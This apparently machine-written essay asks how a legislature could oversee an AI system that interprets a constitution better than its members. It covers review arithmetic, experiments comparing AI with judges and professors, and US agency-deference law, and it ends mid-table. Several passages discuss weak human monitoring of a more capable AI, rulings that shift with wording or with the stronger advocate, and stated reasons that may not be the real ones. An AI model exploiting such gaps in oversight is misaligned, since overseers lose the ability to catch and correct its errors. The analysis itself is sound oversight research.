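# Legislative override of an AI interpreter that reasons about law better than the legislators

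## The arrangement and the two ways it can fail

In a legislative override, an elected legislature sets aside a court's ruling on what a constitution, charter or bill of rights requires. Canada's federal parliament and provincial legislatures can do this for much of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. All known overrides so far have concerned rulings by human judges. A newer question is how the power would work if the rulings came from an AI system that reasoned about law better than the legislators.

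The *founding text* is the constitution, charter or bill of rights used to test laws and official acts. The *interpreter*, here an AI system, is the body whose reading of that text binds everyone unless the legislature overrides it. The *capability gap* is the difference in legal reasoning ability between the interpreter and the people who review its work. If the gap is wide, legislators can still vote, but they may approve whatever the interpreter rules, or reverse its rulings without understanding them. *Superintelligence and Law* adds a broader worry that legal reasoning other actors cannot understand could make the law itself unintelligible.

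### What an interpreter does

Founding texts use broad words. Suppose a charter protects "privacy of correspondence", and the legislature passes a law that makes phone companies keep records of every call for twelve months. The records include the two numbers, the time and the length of the call, but not what the callers said. Whether the law breaches the charter depends on several smaller questions. Does "correspondence" mean only the content of a message, like the letter inside an envelope, or also the address on the outside, which a postman could always read? Does a company invade privacy by keeping a record, or does the invasion begin when a police officer asks to see it? If the charter allows reasonable limits on its rights, as Canada's does, the interpreter must also weigh how far the records help to solve crimes against how much they reveal about people's lives.

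Careful lawyers could disagree at each of these steps. A good reason for the wide reading is that a year of call records may show that someone rang a cancer clinic, then a solicitor, then a sister abroad. The narrow reading stays closer to the word's ordinary meaning and leaves elected members more room to make policy.

Constitutional systems differ in who has the final say on such questions. *Relation between political constitutionalism and weak-form judicial review* defines strong-form review as a system in which courts determine in detail what the constitution requires and order the political branches to comply. The usual example is the United States. Lemieux observes in *Judicial Supremacy, Judicial Power, and the Finality of Constitutional Rulings* that people there widely assume the Supreme Court has the final say on what the constitution means. Under weak-form review, the legislature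 may re-examine and reject the court's reading in the ordinary course of its business.

*Rights as the Domain of Weak-Form Review* describes two versions of weak-form review. In the British version, a court can only declare a law incompatible with the bill of rights, and the law stays in force until Parliament changes it. In the Canadian version, a court can strike a law down, but the legislature can restore it through a "notwithstanding" clause. If the legislature does nothing, the law therefore survives in the British version but not in the Canadian one. The arrangement considered here follows the Canadian version, so a legislature that never reads one of the AI's rulings has in effect accepted it.

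Unlike an amendment, which changes the words of the founding text for every later case, an override sets aside one ruling about the text and leaves its words unchanged.

The latest authority on the Canadian clause is the Supreme Court of Canada's *English Montreal School Board v. Quebec (Attorney General)* (2026), decided on 27 November. It concerned a 2019 Quebec law that bars people in public-facing state jobs from wearing religious symbols at work. Quebec had invoked the clause pre-emptively, when it passed the law, and six of the seven judges held that it could. Chief Justice Richard Wagner wrote for the majority that a valid override needs neither an earlier judicial decision nor any substantive justification, according to CBA National Magazine's *Supreme Court upholds Quebec’s secularism law* (2026). The judges also held, by four to three, that a court may still declare such a law inconsistent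 with the Charter, though they made no such declaration in this case.

A Canadian override can therefore be lawful and wholly uninformed. If the legislature acts in advance, its members have no ruling to read, so the problem of reviewing a better reasoner arises only when the ruling comes first.

Doubts about whether legislators can do this work predate AI. Tushnet, in *Weak-Form Judicial Review*, asked how well legislatures in weak-form systems evaluate constitutional questions, and concluded that the model succeeds only if legislators have a particular commitment to constitutional values. Legislators can have that commitment without matching a court's skill, but it might not be enough when the interpreter is an AI. A member who cares deeply about privacy may still be unable to see which step of a long argument fails.

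### Where the idea of an AI interpreter comes from

Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman worked out the idea in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Courts were a small part of their subject. They argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue chosen goals for millions of years. Like judges, such an institution would have to decide how old goals apply to situations that nobody foresaw.

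Their answer is to store the goal as one or more minds, which can consider the details of a case and reach a conclusion. One such mind could be an AI system that interprets the rules it was built to embody. In their example, it might have to decide what "preserving democracy" means. When an unclear case came up, the institution would start a fresh copy of the AI, give it the relevant facts and ask for a verdict. The fresh copy would have no earlier experience that could have shifted its values.

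They leaned towards one central interpreter, at least for an institution with complicated goals. The institution could then devote substantial resources to getting the interpretation right. Its other AI systems would need only accurate beliefs about what the interpreter would decide and the motivation to follow it. In ambiguous cases, everyone would act on the same judgment call. They conceded that a central interpreter is a single point of failure, and suggested having several that resolve any disagreements before anyone relies on the result.

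They also asked how anyone would notice that the interpreter had gone wrong. One test is whether its verdict changes with the order in which it receives the arguments. Another is to give a less-informed copy of the same system a short, accurate summary of the better-informed copy's thinking, and see whether it is confident that the other has broken a rule it never wanted broken. The less-informed copy is in a position somewhat like a legislature's, but legislators would usually lack the interpreter's ability as well as its information. The essay's argument assumes AI of roughly human level and testers who are typically as competent as the system they test. For stronger systems, the three researchers hoped that many fast testers together could keep up with one slightly more capable system. Their safeguards therefore give little guidance for cases where the reviewers are much less capable than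 the system.

William MacAskill brought the idea closer to constitutional law in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). In his scenario, a dominant power aligns an AGI with a constitution, gives it the means of enforcement, and has military and police AI systems consult it in disputes. The original system could be reloaded to check its successors, which MacAskill compares to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. A single country could set up the same arrangement within its borders. The scenario includes no way for a legislature to overrule the AGI, and MacAskill argues that such a constitution could operate indefinitely. According to Forethought's earlier essay, it is plausibly good for an institution to be stable against everything except a few endorsed sources of change, such as democratic voting.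 A legislative override would be one way to provide for such change.

These proposals have little to do with the "constitutions" that AI companies write for their own models, which *Living constitutions* (2026) discusses. Those documents describe the values and behaviour that developers want from a model, and developers use them in training. They govern the AI itself, whereas an AI interpreter reads a text that governs a state.

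No state has such an interpreter, and official opinion in late 2026 is strongly against having one. The British government holds that humans must always retain control over AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", whose first guardrail is that AI does what people want and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. A UN Special Rapporteur, an independent expert appointed by the organisation, wrote in a 2025 report that the right to an impartial tribunal requires access to a human judge. Draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, the European human rights organisation, go further and provide that generative AI outputs in court are never binding.

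An override would not satisfy all of these demands. It lets people step in, as Burnham asks, but does not ensure that they can tell when they should. The Special Rapporteur's objection would still apply, because a legislature is no substitute for a human judge. A ruling that binds until the legislature acts is also still a binding output.

Nobody has tried the arrangement, so evidence about it has to come from similar cases: experiments on AI legal reasoning, courts that review expert agencies, parliaments that take advice from Attorneys-General, and people who overrule algorithms. Each resembles the arrangement only in some respects, and how well the evidence applies varies.

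### Rubber stamps and uninformed reversals

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) splits human oversight into monitoring, which is knowing what a system is doing and noticing when it goes wrong, and intervention, which is being able to stop or override it. A power of override lets legislators intervene but does not help them monitor. Legislators who cannot tell a right ruling from a wrong one will either leave rulings alone or reverse some for reasons other than legal error, such as party advantage or public anger.

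Two rates distinguish these failures from useful review. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong rulings that the legislature overrides, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right rulings that it overrides. In *rubber-stamp deference*, the legislature lets rulings stand, right or wrong, so both rates are near zero. In *uninformed reversal*, it overrides right and wrong rulings at about the same rate. The override power is meaningful to the extent that the hit rate exceeds the false-alarm rate.

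| Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Pattern | Right outcomes in 1,000 rulings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | Rubber stamp | 900 |
| 30% | 30% | Uninformed reversal | 660 |
| 60% | 2% | Useful review | 942 |

The last column assumes that the interpreter gets 100 of the 1,000 rulings wrong, and that an override always turns a wrong outcome into a right one and vice versa. Uninformed reversal is far worse than doing nothing, because most of the rulings it overturns were sound.

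Review helps less as the interpreter gets better. If only 10 rulings in 1,000 were wrong, the legislature in the bottom row would correct 6 of them and spoil about 20 good ones, so a rubber stamp would have done less harm. When reviewers correct 60% of wrong rulings and overturn 2% of right ones, review breaks even at about 32 wrong rulings in 1,000. Reviewers of a very accurate interpreter therefore need to be more accurate themselves, and above all need a low false-alarm rate. This arithmetic counts every ruling equally, but in practice one uncorrected error about who may vote could outweigh twenty needless overrides on minor matters.

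The number of overrides is a poor measure of their quality. The useful reviewers in the table override 78 rulings in 1,000. A legislature that overrode 78 rulings at random would have the same total, and both of its rates would be near 8%.

The two rates come from signal detection theory, which separates how well an observer tells two things apart from how readily the observer raises the alarm. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, show why one rate alone is not enough. They had five AI models audit restaurant recommendations against customer reviews. Some recommendations were correct and others contained a planted error, and the researchers varied how detailed an account of its own checking each one included. The models caught 99.3% of the errors when there was no such account and 100% when the account was most detailed. But the most susceptible model's false-alarm rate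 climbed from 58% to 96% as the accounts grew longer, so that it was rejecting almost every recommendation, correct or not.

The overseers in that experiment were AI models that always had the evidence against each planted error. The figures therefore don't predict how legislators would respond to a constitutional ruling, but the method of measurement still applies. It also shows what the two failures may have in common. A legislature that overrides 30% of wrong rulings and 30% of right ones either cannot tell them apart or does not use the ability. The same may be true of a legislature that overrides no rulings, though it acts less readily. Its members might even be able to tell the difference but never examine the rulings.

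### What counts as a wrong ruling

Neither rate is defined until someone decides which rulings are wrong, and a ruling can be wrong in two ways. It may misread the text. In the call-records case, the interpreter might have overlooked a clause that permits limits for criminal investigation, or taken the law to cover the content of calls when it covers only numbers and times. Or it may read the text well but produce a result that informed legislators would reject, because they would accept a year of stored records to help find kidnappers. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) draws a similar distinction for AI oversight generally, between inaccurate and unfair outputs.

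A ruling can be right in one sense and wrong in the other, so a legislature may have a high hit rate for unwanted results and a low one for legal mistakes. The second sense needs the word "informed" because, without it, any ruling that a majority disliked would count as wrong and every override would be a hit by definition. The test is what members would decide if they understood the ruling and its consequences, which may differ from how they actually vote.

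Suppose the interpreter strikes down the call-records law, holding that "correspondence" covers the fact of a call as well as its content, and that twelve months of records on everyone is too much. The legislature has 90 days to respond, and if it does nothing, the law falls. If it passes an override, phone companies must go on keeping the records, and the charter still protects "privacy of correspondence" in the same words.

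Rubber-stamp deference might look like prudence here. The opinion is long, no member wants to be the one who misread it, and the 90 days run out. Uninformed reversal might look like resolve. For example, a kidnapping leads the news in the sixth week, and a majority votes to keep the law without anyone having worked through the ruling. Either outcome may be right, but the process fails because the members would have acted the same way whether or not the ruling deserved to stand. The deadline also favours the interpreter, because letting it pass during a summer recess or a crowded timetable has the same effect as voting to accept the ruling.

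## Finding out what the interpreter is better at

Members who want to catch wrong rulings without overturning right ones need to know where the interpreter is likely to go wrong. A single score for legal ability would not help them much, because a ruling involves several kinds of work, and an AI system may do some of them far better than a person and others no better at all. The call-records case involves six:

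- finding sources, such as every earlier ruling on letters, telegrams and telephones;
- applying a rule, for instance noticing that a statute caps the storage of personal data at six months;
- following precedent, which here means deciding whether an old ruling on postal addresses governs call records;
- reading ordinary meaning, or what most speakers take "correspondence" to cover;
- applying an open standard, such as whether a year of records on everyone is a "reasonable" limit;
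- weighing values, in this case privacy against the detection of crime.

Researchers have tested some of these parts more than others. They have compared AI systems with judges, law professors, law students and members of the public, but not with legislators, and few of their questions were about a constitution.

### Sources, rules and precedent

The evidence on precedent comes from an experiment that researchers first ran on real judges. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn gave US federal judges 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international war crimes tribunal. Each judge received one of four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic and a weak precedent either supported or opposed the lower court's decision. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's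 character, but it had no detectable effect.

Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the same appeal that 31 federal judges had decided. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, while the judges showed the opposite pattern. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge, by asking it to predict how a panel would rule or by telling it to consider sympathy. GPT-4o acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), a summary that another AI model drafted and Posner and Saran lightly edited.

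GPT-4o followed precedent more consistently than the judges did, but it is less clear whether its decisions were better law. The precedent was weak, and a good lawyer considers how much weight an earlier decision deserves before following it.

The difference was starker when Posner and Saran turned to rules. They used a fictitious car accident case that Klerman and Spamann (2024), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, had given 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide. The accident happened in one US state and both parties lived in another, so the judges had to work out which state's law governed. Some had to apply a fixed rule, which selects the law of the place of the accident, and others a looser standard, which selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of its answers. The judges did so in 52% of theirs,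 about the same as if they had picked between the two states at random.

Spamann and Klerman add in *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (2023) that judges who should have used the looser standard tended to decide by the fixed rule instead. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner similarly said in an April 2026 lecture that AI models applied the governing rules consistently and without mistake, while judges sometimes got the facts or the law wrong.

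This is the best evidence of a capability gap in any part of legal reasoning, but it rests on one problem with a settled answer. Judges with a week and a law clerk would probably do better than judges with 50 minutes. But most legislators have less legal training than a federal judge, so the gap between them and an interpreter in applying rules may well be wider.

AI systems have a mixed record at finding sources. Courts keep receiving filings with citations that AI systems invented, as Posner noted in the same lecture. This fault is less worrying than others because a clerk can look up a citation and find that it does not exist. A source that the AI overlooked is harder to spot, since nothing in the ruling points to it.

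General tests of legal ability show steady but small gains. On 1 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's *LegalBench*, a public set of legal reasoning tasks, with 88.56%. GPT-5 scored 86.02%, and a March 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 84.32%, so scores rose about four points in more than a year. A likely reason is that the tasks no longer separate strong models from very strong ones. The leaderboard also compares models only with each other, so it cannot show how far any of them is ahead of a legislator.

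### Ordinary meaning and open standards

Legislators are better placed to judge ordinary meaning, because they speak the language themselves and AI systems have done poorly at it. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and OpenAI's older GPT-4 on 138 insurance scenarios. In one, the models had to decide whether a contractor's insurance for "landscaping" work covered him after a girl injured herself on a trampoline that he had set into her family's garden.

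The team put each question in nine forms. One swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", and another asked whether the policy did *not* cover him. Such small changes could reverse a model's answer. The models' answers also correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 American English speakers who judged the same disputes. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a larger test, with more than 800,000 queries to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, whose answers shifted over time and looked arbitrary.

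Suppose an interpreter takes "correspondence" to include call records when asked whether a law breaches the charter, but to exclude them when asked whether the law is consistent with it. Whoever words the question then determines the outcome, and Purushothama and colleagues warn that parties with a stake in the case could exploit this.

Their method may overstate the problem for current systems. They measured the probability of the first word of each answer, so the models could not reason first, and GPT-4 was the only commercial model they tested. Models that reason before answering may be steadier, but this has not been shown.

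Models agreed more closely with people on open standards such as "reasonable". In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) compared the answers of 26 models from six companies with those of 500 people on 25 legal questions that call for a number, such as how many minutes a police traffic stop should take, or for how many weeks police may track a suspect's car by GPS without a warrant. Each model answered each question 20 times. Its answers mostly fell within the range that people gave but varied less, and some models treated a flexible standard as if it were a fixed number.

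The models also tended to favour governments and corporations more than people did, and their answers were closer to those of white, male, older and more educated respondents. Patel and colleagues call these results suggestive. The models could reply only with a number, so nobody knows how much of this tendency would remain in a reasoned opinion.

Even a slight bias towards the government would be a serious fault in an interpreter of a charter of rights, and legislators would find it hard to discover. The interpreter would uphold laws that it should strike down, but legislators have little reason to study a ruling that upholds their law. They would mostly study the rulings that struck laws down, which the bias did not affect.

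### Arguments and values

The strongest evidence for AI on questions where the law gives no single answer comes from the teaching of contract law. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*, Salinas, Frieders and colleagues (2026) recruited 16 professors from 14 US law schools to write the kind of questions students ask after class, and selected 40 of them. Each professor then answered ten questions written by someone else, spending about three minutes on each and doing no research. Two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions in August 2025. NotebookLM draws on documents that a user supplies, in this case the course textbook.

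The professors then made 2,918 blind comparisons between pairs of answers, choosing the one they would rather give a student. AI answers won 75.33% of their comparisons with professors' answers. The best professor won about half of the comparisons with AI, and the weakest won 3%. The professors flagged 3.53% of AI answers as harmful to learning, compared with 12.06% of their colleagues' answers.

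The type of question made little difference. Gemini won 77.17% of contests on recalling a case or statute and 74.24% on hypotheticals. Hypotheticals ask how the law applies to new facts, so they are closer to an interpreter's work. NotebookLM had access to the textbook but still lost most of its contests with Gemini, even on questions that the textbook answered.

To cover newer models, the team had Llama-4 Maverick, another AI system, act as judge after checking that it agreed with the professors' majority about as well as the most typical professor did. Every AI model it ranked beat the professors on average, and Claude Opus 4.7 came first.

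The answers were about 90 words long and covered contract law. A professor with a day and a library would write something much better, and perhaps the AI would too. The sample also leans towards elite schools, since only 16 of the 60 professors who had used the textbook took part. Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* quotes one of the researchers, Julian Nyarko, as saying that the team does not advocate wholesale adoption of AI tutors.

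Language models have done less well on longer work. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the qualifying exam for members of Poland's National Board of Appeal, which decides public procurement disputes. The models did satisfactorily on the multiple-choice test of legal knowledge, but none reached the pass mark on the written judgment. Stronger models have appeared since, but the result is still a reason not to infer from good short answers that a system can write a sound ruling.

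AI systems also agree with one another more than lawyers do. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners trained by the Thai Bar Council and 26 models marked the same 15 exam answers. They all agreed where the marking rules were explicit. Where the rules left a point open to interpretation, the examiners split between two coherent readings, while 22 of the models adopted or came close to the reading most examiners preferred.

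A legislature may ask other AI systems for a second opinion on a ruling. If 22 systems agree with the interpreter because similar training has pushed them all towards the same reading, their agreement is much weaker evidence than members may think. The systems might also miss the same minority reading as the interpreter, even though a good human lawyer would have raised it.

Models differ, however. Rizner, in *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, describes choosing a legal AI model as choosing among competing philosophies of contract, and advises lawyers to check important advice with several systems. If models differ in the same way over charters, members are choosing values when they select the interpreter. Some critics hold that a legislature should not delegate such choices, however able the system.

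### Better advocates, different rulings

The parties who argue before an interpreter will not be equally good at it. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested how much the quality of the advocate affects an AI judge's decision. They used 15 appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in each appeal, so competent lawyers had disagreed about every case.

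Several AI models, chosen to vary in ability, wrote arguments for each side. Other models acted as judges, each given the facts and a pair of opposing arguments. The law and the facts stayed the same, so the verdict should not have changed with the quality of the advocate. The judges proved persuadable, and Suttle and Lillis then examined why, looking at the order, number, legal content and rhetoric of the arguments. How persuadable a model appeared also depended on whether it heard one advocate or two.

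A judge must be somewhat open to persuasion because, as Suttle and Lillis point out, a hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the result. But it is a problem if the judge sides with whoever argues best. In the call-records case, the government and the phone companies could pay for the strongest AI advocates available, while a small privacy group might rely on a volunteer and a free chatbot. The interpreter might then uphold the law because its defenders had more money.

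Sympathy did not sway GPT-4o in the war crimes appeal, but that offers little reassurance here, because a system can resist one improper influence and not another. Suttle and Lillis review earlier research which found that larger models, and models that reason before answering, are harder to persuade. That suggests a future interpreter would resist persuasion better, though most of the research concerned factual, moral or policy questions, with one persuader instead of two.

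### Whether departing from the rules is a weakness

Posner and Saran dispute the assumption made so far that following the law counts as a success. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport (2025) quote, they write that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength", because judges can depart from a rule that would produce a bad result. They also point out that GPT-4o decided as the students did, and argue that it must therefore be a worse judge than the professionals, unless students are better judges than professionals.

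The argument depends on experienced judges being better than students partly because they depart from the rules. The evidence that these departures make them better is mixed. Sympathy influenced judges in the war crimes appeal, as one would expect if they were tempering the law with fairness. But in the car accident case, Klerman and Spamann found no sign that sympathy affected the outcome, and the judges still followed the law only about half the time. Apart from some bias towards plaintiffs, those departures look more like confusion than attempts at fairness.

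Judges also do not always see departure as their job. Norton, the chief judge of a US bankruptcy court, says she will reluctantly create a bad precedent if the law and evidence compel it. She may add a footnote saying she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider.

A strict interpreter could even suit a legislature with an override. The interpreter would work out what the text and the precedents require, and members could make an exception where the result was bad. Posner's concern about an inflexible judge is most serious when nobody else can change the result.

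For this to work, members would have to know that the interpreter is strict, and its opinions alone would not prove it. Posner said in his lecture that AI systems give plausible reasons for their decisions, but that it is unclear whether those reasons produced the decisions.

### Volokh's persuasion test

*Chief Justice Robots*, a 2019 paper by UCLA law professor Eugene Volokh, proposes judging an AI system by its work rather than by how it reaches its decisions. A computer and, say, ten average performers in the same field do the same tasks, and a panel of experts judges the results without knowing who produced them. The computer passes if it does at least as well as the average performer. For a supreme court, the right comparison would be with experienced appellate judges.

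Volokh judges an opinion by whether it persuades the panel. An AI judge would write the most persuasive argument it could for each possible result, compare them, and adopt the result with the strongest argument. Volokh thinks people should in principle accept software as a judge if it can regularly win opinion-writing competitions against human judges and is secure against hacking.

Salinas and colleagues came close to running this test. Their expert professors did not know which answers came from AI, and the AI answers did better, at least for very short answers.

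Several scholars argue that good results are not enough. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that even an accurate prediction of what a good judge would decide rests on patterns in legal texts, and so does not supply the reasons that a valid decision needs. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) similarly argues that fluent AI text hides the fact that no one has done the work that makes a judge's opinion legitimate. Cox (2026) takes a middle position. He argues that human judges cannot give the kind of explanation that critics demand of machines, so the demand is no reason to prefer human judges. But he adds that uncertainty about which values should decide hard cases also weakens the claim that machines decide better.

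A legislature faces a more practical difficulty because its members would be the panel. Volokh reasons that if the argument for a result persuades the panel, its members have concluded that the result is correct. How reliable their conclusion is depends on whether they can recognise a bad argument, and most legislators, unlike the members of Volokh's panel, are not experts in the subject.

Suppose the interpreter can write two opinions on the call-records law, one for each reading of "correspondence", and that either would convince 80% of the members who read it. Which reading most members accept then depends on which opinion they receive. If members accept 80% of opinions whether or not they are sound, they reject 20% of the sound ones and 20% of the unsound ones, so their reversals are still uninformed, only less frequent. Volokh's procedure could make matters worse, because it selects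 the result that is easiest to defend persuasively, and a very able author can do that for a wrong result too.

Salinas and colleagues found that professors whose own answers did well preferred AI answers about as often as professors whose answers did badly. The team reads this as evidence that the AI answers had broad appeal. It would also be consistent with flaws that none of the professors, even the strongest, could see in a short answer. Longer answers also tended to win, but length and other surface features explained only part of the AI advantage.

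Volokh's test works better when a ruling is wrong because informed legislators would reject its result. Their reaction is then the right measure, as long as the opinion has described the consequences accurately. For legal errors, persuasion needs an independent check, such as a known answer or an opponent skilled enough to attack the argument. Researchers have tried using such opponents in debate experiments.

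### What a legislature should test first

| Part of the work | Main evidence | State of the capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Finding sources | Salinas and colleagues: AI won about 77% of contests on recalling cases and statutes | Shown for short answers; invented citations remain a risk |
| Applying a rule | GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of answers, 61 judges in 52% | Shown, on one problem |
| Following precedent | Posner and Saran: precedent moved GPT-4o but not 31 judges | Shown for consistency, not for judging how much a precedent should count |
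| Ordinary meaning | Purushothama and colleagues: answers changed with the wording | Not shown; older models did badly |
| Open standards | Patel and colleagues: models broadly matched 500 people | Not shown; possible lean towards government |
| Weighing values | Salinas and colleagues: professors preferred AI answers on policy | Projected for rulings on a founding text |

The idea that an AI interpreter will reason about a charter better than expert lawyers is also a projection. These experiments do not show it, but it is reasonable to plan for, given how quickly models have improved.

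Before relying on an interpreter, a legislature should test it on disputes about the legislature's founding text that arose after the model's training ended, so that the model cannot repeat an answer it has already seen. The test should include both disputes whose answers independent lawyers agree on and disputes that are still open. The legislature's lawyers and a few members should work on the same disputes, so that the test measures the gap between their ability and the interpreter's.

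Testers can also check for the known weaknesses. They can ask the same question in several wordings and count how often the ruling changes. They can give the stronger advocate to the other side and see whether that side now wins. To test for bias towards government, they can write pairs of cases that differ only in who benefits, such as one in which a public agency demands records and another in which a tenants' association demands the same records for the same purpose.

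Testers should also ask follow-up questions. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) describes how the lawyer Adam Unikowsky had Claude Opus 4 answer the questions that US Supreme Court justices had asked him in a real case. He concluded that a robot lawyer would be an above-average Supreme Court advocate, although the model sometimes missed the point of a question. Ho and Martin want courts to have a secure testing environment that the judiciary controls. A legislature would likewise need a testing environment independent of the company that supplies its interpreter.

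A legislature may need more test cases than it expects. An interpreter at the break-even error rate for useful review, about 32 wrong rulings in 1,000, would still get 20 test cases in a row right about half the time. To be 95% confident that the error rate is lower, a legislature would need about 93 correct answers in a row for each kind of work. That is feasible for rules and precedent, where lawyers can agree on the answers. Lawyers often cannot agree on the answers for open standards and values, so testing will not settle whether members should leave the interpreter's rulings on them alone.

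A new version of the interpreter would have to be retested, since it might do worse than the old one. When Salinas and colleagues ranked models with their AI judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro placed below the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

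## Sorting the disagreement: legal error, choice of values, or an unwanted text

From tests, members can learn how often an interpreter goes wrong in each kind of legal work. They still have to decide what to do about a particular ruling that many of them dislike. People object to rulings for different reasons, and the interpreter's greater skill is a good answer to some objections and no answer to others. An objection may concern:

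- a *misreading*: the interpreter got the founding text, an earlier ruling or the facts wrong;
- a *value choice*: the text left more than one defensible answer, and the interpreter picked one;
- an *unwanted text*: the interpreter read the text correctly, but people no longer want the rule in it.

One way to tell these objections apart is to ask what would change the objector's mind. A member who alleges a misreading should drop the objection if a lawyer points to a clause the member had missed. A member who objects to a value choice may accept every legal step and still think the interpreter gave privacy too much weight. A member who objects to the text itself agrees that the ruling is legally correct but still wants the cancelled statute back.

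The interpreter's greater legal skill is strong evidence against a claim that it misread the law. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the interpreter gets 95% of such questions right, the legislature's lawyers get 80% right, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the interpreter is right about 83% of the time. The lawyers' dissent raises the chance that the ruling is wrong from 5% to 17%, which is a good reason to review the ruling but a weak one for reversing it. How sure members should be before they override also depends on how much harm would come from overriding a correct ruling or keeping a wrong one.

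Legal skill matters less when the choice is between values. A better lawyer can rule out readings that the text excludes and work out how each remaining reading would affect other laws, but that does not settle how much privacy people should give up for a better chance of finding a kidnapper. Eric Alston and William Lehr's abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Alston and Lehr on Human Adjudication* (2026), describes three sources of hard cases, all present in the call-records case. One is novelty, since nobody wrote "correspondence" with call records in mind. Another is imprecision, because even settled facts may not show which side of a standard like "reasonable" a case falls on. The last is incommensurability, meaning that no common scale measures privacy against the detection of crime.

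Alston and Lehr argue that better AI will not remove these limits, because a judge in a hard case is deciding which values to weigh the evidence against. That may be too strong, since a very capable interpreter might accurately predict which values informed legislators would settle on. But if their informed choice is the standard, the legislators are the best evidence of it when they disagree with the prediction.

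When legislators object to the text itself, legal skill hardly matters, because they and the interpreter agree on what the text means. The interpreter could still warn them about the side effects of abandoning the rule, but it is up to them whether to keep it.

### Sorting the call-records ruling

Members could object in several ways to the ruling that struck down the call-records law.

One member says the interpreter misread the law by overlooking a clause that allows limits for criminal investigation. Anyone can check whether the clause exists, but deciding whether it covers records of people nobody suspects takes more legal skill.

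Another says that "correspondence" should mean only the content of a message. How to classify this objection depends on earlier rulings. If the interpreter ignored a binding precedent that the address on an envelope is unprotected, it misread the law. If no precedent settles the point, the interpreter had to choose between two defensible readings.

A third thinks twelve months is reasonable. This disagreement is mostly about values, but it also depends on facts. Police figures might show that investigators almost never ask for records more than three months old, or that they often need ten-month-old ones. If the interpreter got those figures wrong, members can correct them without deciding how much privacy matters. Once everyone agrees on the figures, any remaining disagreement is about how to weigh privacy against investigators' needs.

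A fourth member accepts the whole ruling but says that the privacy clause is out of date. The usual remedy for an unwanted text is to amend it. An override is quicker, but the interpreter will apply the same clause to the next surveillance law. Members who keep overriding for this reason end up with an unamended charter they no longer believe in.

Sorting the steps of a ruling is therefore more useful than sorting the ruling as a whole. A misreading justifies an override only if the result depended on it. If the interpreter misread the investigation clause but would have struck down the law anyway for covering everyone, correcting the misreading would not change the result.

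### American courts and expert agencies

American courts have faced a version of this problem since at least the 1940s, because federal agencies have to interpret the statutes they administer. In *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.* (1944), workers at a Texas meat-packing plant wanted overtime pay for nights spent on the premises in case of fire. The official who administered the wage law had published his views on waiting time. The Supreme Court held that such views do not bind judges, but have "power to persuade" that depends on how thorough, well reasoned and consistent they are.

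*Chevron* (1984) went further. The Environmental Protection Agency had read "stationary source" of pollution to mean a whole plant, which let a company offset higher emissions from one machine with cuts at another. The Court told judges to proceed in two steps. They first checked for misreadings, using every ordinary tool of interpretation to find out whether Congress had settled the question, and applied its answer if it had. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, they had to treat the question as a choice for the agency and accept any permissible reading it offered, even if they would have chosen another.

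Forty years later, the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a case about a fisheries rule. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means and may treat the agency's view only as information. He argued that a statute has a best reading even when judges find it ambiguous, and that agencies "have no special competence" in resolving ambiguities, while courts do. Roberts accepted that the best reading may be that Congress left the agency a choice, as Congress often does with words like "reasonable". Judges then check only that the agency stayed within its limits and reasoned properly. If Congress dislikes the result, it can revise the statute.

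In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave examples, including whether the western gray squirrels of Washington State are a "distinct" population that the Endangered Species Act protects. She argued that wildlife biologists would answer that better than a judge relying on a dictionary. Other questions involve trade-offs between competing goods, and she thought an agency should decide these because it reports to a President who answers to voters.

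*Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts* (Goodwin and Holm, 2026) covers 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months after the decision. The table groups them by how the court reached its result.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency's reading won |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled it | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| The statute gave the agency a choice | 18 | 16 |
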